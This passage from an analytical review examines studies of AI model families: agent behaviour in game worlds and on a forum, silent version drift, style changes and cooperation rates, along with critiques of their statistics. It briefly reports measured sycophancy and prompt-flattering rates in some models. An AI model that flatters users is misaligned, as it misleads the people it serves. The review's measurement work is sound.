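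Cloos and colleagues tested the influence of these notes by erasing one piece of knowledge from a copy of an agent and comparing the copy with the original. Each had an hour to complete a set task. Agent 2 had learned that throwing the rock hard creates new cubes. Without that note, it built two five-block towers instead of six, while its scores on three other tasks did not change significantly. Agent 7 built taller towers when the researchers erased its false belief. These results are stronger evidence than the simulated towns that a chance discovery or mistake can shape an agent's later behavior, because the researchers changed the memory and kept the model the same.

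Cloos and colleagues report that the tendency to play varies between models, but each family ran in its own coding assistant (Claude in Claude Code, GPT in Codex and Kimi in Kimi Code). These programs have different default instructions and tools, so a difference between Claude and GPT agents could come from either the model or the program. Researchers would need to run each model in more than one program to separate the two influences.

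A comparison within the Claude family avoids this problem but raises the question of capability again. A judge model scored ten-hour transcripts for four signs of play: inventing rules, repeating activities with variations, make-believe, and pursuing goals for their own sake. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5 on each sign, with Sonnet 4.5 in between. The scores add up every episode of play, so an agent that gets more done in ten hours can score higher without being more playful in each episode. Opus 4.7 is also larger and newer than the other two models.

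### Fourteen models in one harness

In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 14 recent models in the same harness, Claude Code, with the same instructions and tools, and put them in one shared survival game for seven hours. The agents could gather food, make equipment, build houses and fight monsters in dungeons. They could give commands one at a time or write programs that kept running between responses. The table gives progress scores out of 100 for seven of the models.

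| Model | Survival | Combat | Building | Crafting | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 85.2 | 8,039 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.6 | 3.9 | 100.0 | 63.7 | 14,607 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59.6 | 23.7 | 72.7 | 49.7 | 18,439 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.3 | 2.8 | 100.0 | 69.4 | 1,935 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 | 8.5 | 72.7 | 42.9 | 2,637 |
| Grok 4.7 | 60.5 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 50.6 | 9,657 |
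| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.4 | 0.0 | 28.8 | 36.3 | 4,298 |

GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 survived about as well as the Claude models. Although the games and model versions differ, this result makes it less likely that the deaths in the GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast towns reflect a lasting family trait. The two Gemini models differed widely, and the smaller one spent 73% of its recorded activity moving around.

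The agents' interests also differed within families. Claude Opus 5 built a complete house but never got past the first dungeon floor, while Opus 5.5 built nothing, made the best equipment and defeated two bosses. This could reflect a difference between versions or just how one run went, since an agent that spends hours on a house has less time for dungeons. Lin and colleagues did only one run and say repeated runs are necessary.

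The families may differ in how active they are. The three Claude models in the table took between 3 and 10 times as many actions as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon. But Gemini built its house by writing programs to handle the repetitive work, so a low count doesn't mean a model was passive. The shared harness, Claude Code, is made by Anthropic and may have suited Anthropic's models better, which took the top three places overall. When Bowman and colleagues ran OpenAI's models in a harness built for Claude, GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool errors in some conversations.

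Five agents finished the walls, roof and furniture of a house, but only three fitted a lock, although it took just two pieces of wood and a stone and the instructions were on the same page. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, moved on when the game's counter reached 37 out of 37 pieces. Forgetting the lock could look like carelessness in a personality study, but it doesn't distinguish Claude from GPT, because one model from each family forgot it and another Claude model remembered it.

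The agents also barely cooperated. Over the seven hours, they made one trade, and two pairs formed teams but never entered a dungeon together. They had no free-text chat, so the result is hard to compare with the active politics of the simulated towns. A model may appear sociable in one world and solitary in another only because the two worlds allow different kinds of contact.

### Changing the model or its instruction files

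In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared the model's influence on agents' behavior with that of written instructions. They ran 13 agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents. All used the same harness, OpenClaw, which reads a personality file and a file of operating rules at the start of each session. Four agents differed from a control agent in their personality file, four in their model and four in their operating rules.

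| What varied | Average words per post or comment |
|---|---|
| Personality file, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Oracle 9, Mirror 84, Contrarian 122, Explainer 261 |
| Model, with the default files | GPT-5.4 96, Qwen 3.6 Plus 144, Claude Sonnet 4.6 191, Claude Opus 4.7 216 |
| Operating rules, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifter 66, Sentinel 85, Maverick 89, Ghost 93 |
| Control, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the default files | 92 |

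The longest average among the personality agents is 28 times the shortest, and Wilson and colleagues conclude that the personality file is the strongest influence on behavior. But the size of this range depends on which personalities they chose. Oracle's file included an instruction to speak rarely, and a one-word limit would have made the range even larger. Without Oracle, the longest average is 3.1 times the shortest. Across the models, including the control's Gemini, the ratio is 2.3, so the choice of model mattered nearly as much as the choice among the other three personalities.

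The messages that started each session also favored the personality file. About every 20 minutes, the personality agents were reminded to engage according to their personality, while the agents with different models were told only to engage with the platform. The control agent, which ran Gemini, also got the personality reminder, so Gemini's difference from the other four models could partly come from the message. Comparisons among those four are fairer because they all received the same message.

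Both Claude agents wrote about twice as much as the GPT agent, although this comparison rests on one agent per model. Wilson and colleagues also suggest that Claude tends to be argumentative, based on how often phrases such as "however" and "I disagree" appeared. The rate per sentence was 20.2% for Sonnet 4.6, 16.3% for Opus 4.7 and 15.4% for GPT-5.4. The difference between Opus and GPT is too small to support a family trait, and the researchers also counted words like "but" and "actually", which don't always signal disagreement.

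Ghost, whose files the researchers wiped every session, joined 11 communities, while Sentinel, which had similarly cautious rules but kept its memory, joined only four. The researchers suggest that an agent without memory can't form habits about where to post. Drifter complicates this explanation because it also had no memory but joined five communities, while Maverick, its counterpart with memory, joined eight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each stayed in one community and Claude Opus 4.7 joined five, so the number of communities doesn't follow model family.

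The experiment does not show whether family differences persist when an agent has a strong personality file. All four personality agents used Gemini, and all four agents with other models used the default file, which encourages opinions and asks for answers as short or thorough as the situation requires. If Claude and GPT agents both received Oracle's file, they might write equally short posts, or Claude's might still be twice as long. Wilson and colleagues propose testing combinations of models and files. Most deployed agents have their own instructions, so a difference that disappears under ordinary instructions would have little practical effect.

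## How much does a family change from one version to the next?

A model may behave differently this month for one of three reasons. The developer may have released a new version under a new name, such as GPT-5.1 after GPT-5. It may have changed the model behind an existing name without announcing it. Or it may have kept the same model but changed how it runs, for example with new hidden instructions, less reasoning before each answer or different hardware. Only the first change shows in the name. The other two can look identical to researchers, who see the model's answers but not its weights (the numbers set by training).

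All three can distort a comparison between families. If a researcher tests Claude in May and GPT in June, anything that changed in between will look like a difference between Claude and GPT. Some changes surprise the developer. Findeis and colleagues mention OpenAI models that kept bringing up goblins because of flawed personality training.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known early study of this problem is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023). They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. In their first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its generated code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

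The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the prime test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so a test made only of composite numbers would have shown a dramatic improvement. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to the test, and the drop in accuracy became 84% to 51%. Much of the June version's code failed because the model had put Markdown symbols around it, which were run as part of the program.

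The criticism weakens the claim about ability, but not the claim about behavior. GPT-4 did switch its usual guess and start formatting its code differently, and either change could break software that relied on the old behavior. The study compared two versions that had their own dated names in the API. The change was hidden only from people who used the plain name "gpt-4", which OpenAI moved from one version to the other.

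### A GPT-4o effect that vanished and came back

An experiment in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) seemed to show a bigger change behind a model name that did include a date. It studied whether a judge model's preferences carry over from one kind of task to another. An agent chose among 11 strategies for prompting a DeepSeek model, such as telling it to work step by step. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline prompt. A win raised the chosen strategy's weight, making the agent more likely to use it again, and a loss lowered the weight by half as much.

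The agent learned one set of weights from visual tasks alone (described in words) and another from text tasks followed by visual tasks. Liu's coupling coefficient measures how far apart the two sets of weights end up:

γ = ‖w_text→visual − w_visual‖ / ‖w_visual‖.

A value of zero means the earlier text tasks had no effect. In May 2026, the average over eight runs was 1.18. In June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same procedure and GPT-4o snapshot name, and all eight runs gave exactly zero. According to Liu, the only plausible explanation is a silent update to the model.

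On June 27, however, Liu accessed the same snapshot through a different API service, and the effect returned. The average was 1.25 with the original rule for updating the weights and 1.01 with a rule that treated wins and losses equally, and none of the ten runs gave zero. A silent update could explain the June zeros only if OpenAI had reversed it within weeks or the two services were supplying different models. Liu takes the effect's return as proof that the first service had not created it, but the result also suggests that the first service may have caused the zeros.

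The zeros themselves look odd. The agent picks its strategies partly at random, so two training runs should end with slightly different weights even if the judge has no preferences. One would expect exact zeros if the weights never changed, perhaps because the calls to GPT-4o failed or the software couldn't read its verdicts.

Liu's other results fit this explanation. With a Qwen judge, 83% of 30 runs gave zero and the average was 0.187, so the other five or so runs must have averaged roughly 1.1, which is as strong as the effect in May. When DeepSeek judged its own answers, 97% of 30 runs gave zero and the average was 0.033, so the one remaining run scored about 1.0. If the judges' preferences had weakened, most runs should show a weaker effect, but these runs are a mixture of exact zeros and full-strength effects. In a separate check with GPT-4o, Liu got zero for both accuracy and the spread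 of the weights, and excluded the result as a data artifact.

A technical failure therefore seems at least as likely as a silent update. The DeepSeek model that wrote the answers might also have changed, because Liu used it under a name with no date. Liu did not store the weights from the May runs, which makes this harder to check.

### Moral judgments under a fixed name

A second 2026 report of drift, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), has a better design. Huang put 20 dilemmas, each setting the greater good against a moral rule, to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 1.35 million trials. Each dilemma appeared in many equivalent forms, so that Huang could separate a model's moral position from its tendency to answer "yes" or choose the option printed first.

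A supplement tracks Claude Sonnet 4.6 over seven weeks. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model's name refers to a fixed snapshot whose weights and configuration do not change. But a measure of Sonnet's tendency to favor the first option fell by 0.091 over that period, on a scale where the strongest possible tendency is 1. This is nearly as large as the 0.11 shift that Huang found when the same model used maximum reasoning. Huang collected the maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others, so that shift may partly reflect the passage of time.

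If Anthropic's documentation is accurate, the weights did not change, so the −0.091 reflects either a change in how the model was served or chance. The amount of reasoning can't explain it, because reasoning was off in that setting, although Huang found that how much Sonnet 4.6 reasoned when left to decide for itself was the least stable part of the system. If serving is responsible, some other part of it must have changed.

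The software that sends a prompt to a model can also change the answers. Command-line programs add their own text to requests, and Huang intercepted the requests to measure it. Even with its settings at the minimum, Claude's program added about 500 characters of instructions and reminders. OpenAI's program added descriptions of four tools, and Gemini's added descriptions of 15. An update to such a program could therefore shift a model's scores even if the model stayed the same. Huang reduced this risk by accessing the model the same way on both dates.

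Chance is harder to rule out. In the breakdown that includes the −0.091, Huang attributes a further 0.034 to everything except time. That estimate uses 11 matched groups and has an interval from −0.028 to 0.153. If the −0.091 is about as uncertain, it is only just distinguishable from zero. A useful control would be an open model that researchers run on their own hardware, where nobody else can change it. If its scores also changed, the test would be the cause.

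Moral positions were much steadier than the pull toward the first option, at least in the three models Huang tested for this. When Huang repeated identical prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two weeks. GPT-5.6 Luna did so only 85.6% of the time, but this looks like ordinary randomness. Drift should make agreement fall over time, but Luna's answers matched 82.5% of the time after about three days and 85.7% after about two weeks. Each model's average moral position changed by 0.007 or less.

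New versions changed those positions far more. Huang rates each model on each dilemma from −1 (follow the rule) to 1 (serve the greater good), averaging 24 forms of the question. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 differ by an average of 0.16 over the 18 dilemmas that every model answered, and Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 differ by 0.17. Each of these three Claude models differs from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna by an average of 0.20 to 0.26. A new release of Sonnet therefore changes its moral positions about three quarters as much as switching from Claude to GPT does.

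The two Gemini models' ratings differed even more. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shared only 16% of the variance in their ratings, compared with an average of 67% for all pairs of models and settings. Gemini 3 Flash shared more variance with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (35%). Flash-Lite is from a smaller tier as well as a later release, so the version change may not explain the whole difference.

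### How far each family's style moved

The best figures on how much style changes between versions come from Findeis and colleagues, who scored 40 traits against GPT-4o. The largest shift between versions on each trait, averaged across the traits, was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini. Claude's figure is stronger evidence of consistency than Gemini's because it covers four versions instead of three, which gives a large shift more chances to appear.

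The table shows how much each family's versions differed on each of the six traits listed earlier, measured as the gap between the highest and lowest published scores.

| Trait | Claude (4 versions) | GPT (3 versions) | Gemini (3 versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | 0.35 | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| Structured formatting | 0.51 | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| Bold and italics | 0.76 | 1.19 | 0.06 |
| Friendly | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
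| Compliments the prompt | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Ends with a question | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.31 |

These six traits changed more than most of the 40, and GPT again changed about twice as much as Claude or Gemini. Gemini still formatted heavily but stopped being flattering. Claude's tone hardly changed, but its formatting increased. GPT's largest changes were in length and layout.

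Most of GPT's change in style came between GPT-5 Chat and GPT-5.1 Chat, and GPT-5.3 Chat then moved partway back. Without GPT-5 Chat, GPT's average gap drops from 0.74 to 0.17, the lowest of the three families, although only two versions remain. Three versions are too few to show that OpenAI generally changes style more than its rivals do.

The step to GPT-5.1 may not have required much retraining. Willison found that GPT-5 appears to receive hidden instructions about answer length through the API, and a new instruction like this could immediately shorten a model's answers. Nobody has tested whether this happened with GPT-5.1.

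The measured change also depends on the judge. Between GPT-5 Chat and GPT-5.1 Chat, casual language fell slightly according to the Gemini judge but rose sharply according to the Claude judge. The drop in verbosity was the same with both judges.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1

In the tournament of 144 traits, Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.831 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which suggests overall continuity, but some individual traits moved a long way. "Poetic" fell from 29th place to 124th. "Patient" rose 62 places and "conservative" 61, while "idealistic" fell 62, "nostalgic" 52 and "enthusiastic" 47.

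The formula for rank correlation shows how these results fit together. With 144 traits, each moving d places, it becomes

1 − Σd² / 497,640.

One trait among 144 can change rank sharply and hardly affect the correlation. "Poetic" fell 95 places, which adds 95² = 9,025 to the sum of squared rank differences but lowers the correlation by only 0.018. Without that fall, the correlation would have been about 0.85.

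By the same formula, a correlation of 0.831 means the squared differences in rank add up to about 84,000, or 584 per trait. The square root of 584 is about 24, so a typical trait moved about 24 places out of 144. The six traits above account for 30% of the 84,000, and the rest is spread over the other 138. Some of the change is noise, but measuring how much would require a repeat run of one model.

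Pairs of models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.763 on this list, so 0.831 is not especially high either. Models broadly agree on the top and bottom of the list, which keeps the correlation high even when the expressive traits in the middle change position freely.

The style scores also measure default answers, while the tournament is based on choices between named traits. GPT-5.1 could still choose "precise" over "playful", as GPT-4o did, and write much shorter answers. The two studies also compare different versions. The figure of 0.26 comes from GPT-5 Chat, GPT-5.1 Chat and GPT-5.3 Chat, while the tournament compares GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 and skips GPT-5.

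Krishna and colleagues think the shifts match OpenAI's tests, in which sycophantic responses fell from 14.5% to under 6%. But OpenAI published that result with GPT-5, so it doesn't directly describe GPT-5.1. In the style scores, the extra compliments disappeared only with GPT-5.1 Chat.

### Cooperation across generations

The largest reported changes between versions are in cooperation games. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's.

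These models met different opponents, so the last column of the table uses the same kind of rough correction as the earlier comparison of Opus 4.6 with GPT-5 Nano. It estimates how often each model would cooperate after the first round if its opponent had cooperated in half of the previous rounds.

| Model | Measured cooperation rate | Estimate with equal opponents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 43% |
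| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% | 20% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Thinking) | 26.5% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 42% |

Both trends remain after the correction, although Google's rise shrinks from 48 points to about 33. Gemini 3 Flash's cooperation also depended more on what its opponent did than Gemini 2.0 Flash's. It cooperated far more often after an opponent cooperated (83.6% versus 12.5%) and less often after an opponent defected (0.3% versus 6.1%).

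OpenAI's fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano came with both a newer generation and a smaller model. Within the GPT-4.1 generation, going from Mini to Nano lowers cooperation by 23 points. Among the Mini models alone, cooperation still fell by 44 points, from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3%.

From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, defection roughly doubles, from about 50% to 94%, and cooperation falls to an eighth of its former rate. Affonso warns that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but that figure is wrong. It is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's.

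The larger models show no steady trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%. The 95% intervals for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 are far apart, so one release appears to have undone most of the decline. Affonso cites Gemini 3 Pro, at 56.2%, as confirmation that Google's rise extends beyond the Flash models. But its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cooperated only 35.7% of the time.

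Claude changed least, with cooperation rising from 70.4% to 71.5% between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and from 69.0% to 70.9% between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Affonso plots a 30-point jump for Claude alongside the other families' generational changes, but that jump is between Haiku and the larger Claude models, so it reflects differences in model size and test conditions rather than change over time. Strategy can change even when average cooperation is stable, as Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in the final round far more often than Sonnet 4.5 did.

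### How much of the spread lies between families

The earlier estimate that the developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in cooperation covered all 25 models, but four of the seven developers supplied only one or two models each. Repeating the calculation for the three largest families better tests Affonso's claim that the developer is the dominant predictor. The total variance in the models' cooperation rates is the sum of the variance between families, which measures how far each family's average lies from the overall average, and the variance within families, which measures how far each model lies from its family's average.

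Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 20 of the 25 models, and each has at least six, counting reasoning modes separately. The rates in Affonso's supplement give averages of 60.15% for Anthropic's six models, 29.60% for OpenAI's eight and 35.33% for Google's six, with an overall average of 40.49%. The part between families is

6(60.15 − 40.49)² + 8(29.60 − 40.49)² + 6(35.33 − 40.49)² ≈ 3,430.

The squared distances of the models from their own family averages add up to about 6,060. The between-family share is therefore 3,430 / (3,430 + 6,060), or 36%. Randomly shuffling the 20 rates among three families of these sizes would give an average share of 11%, so the developer matters. But nearly two thirds of the spread is among models from the same developer.

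The result changes sharply with the size of the models.

| Models | Between-family share | Average share if shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 36% | 11% |
| 11 smaller models | 13% | 20% |
| 9 larger models | 69% | 25% |

Among the smaller models, the developer accounts for no more of the spread than would be expected by chance. Among the larger ones, it accounts for most of the spread, but almost all of that comes from the four larger Claude models. Without them, the difference between OpenAI and Google accounts for 3% of the spread.

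Affonso also states that the developer explains more variance than model size does, but the supplementary table cited for this lists averages and ranges by developer and doesn't compare the two factors. Its averages for the three families (55.2%, 28.3% and 32.2%) are also lower than those calculated from the individual rates. Splitting the 20 models into smaller and larger accounts for 38% of the spread, slightly more than splitting them by developer.

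That 38% reflects differences in opponents as well as size, because the smaller and larger models faced different opponents. Haiku's opponents had cooperated in about half of the rounds it responded to, and Opus 4.6's in 72%. If Haiku had faced Opus's mix of opponents and responded as it did to its own, the gap between them after the first round would have shrunk from about 31 points to 17. Size and developer together account for 61% of the spread. The other 39% is between models that share a developer and size group, most of which differ in version.

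The models' written explanations also set Claude apart. Affonso compared the vocabulary of 41,520 passages and gave each model a score based on a, its average distance from the same developer's models, and b, its average distance from other developers' models:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A positive score means a model's wording is closer to its own family's. Claude models scored between 0.20 and 0.62, while OpenAI's small models scored between −0.54 and −0.68. GPT-4o Mini's explanations were closer to those of Claude Haiku and Gemini models than to those of GPT-5 Nano.

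Claude may look consistent partly because the versions in this study were released close together. They all come from the 4.5 and 4.6 releases, whereas OpenAI's models run from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4 and Google's from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 3.1. Claude 3 Haiku, which is older than any of these Claude models, was much more forgiving, so a longer series of Claude versions might vary much more.
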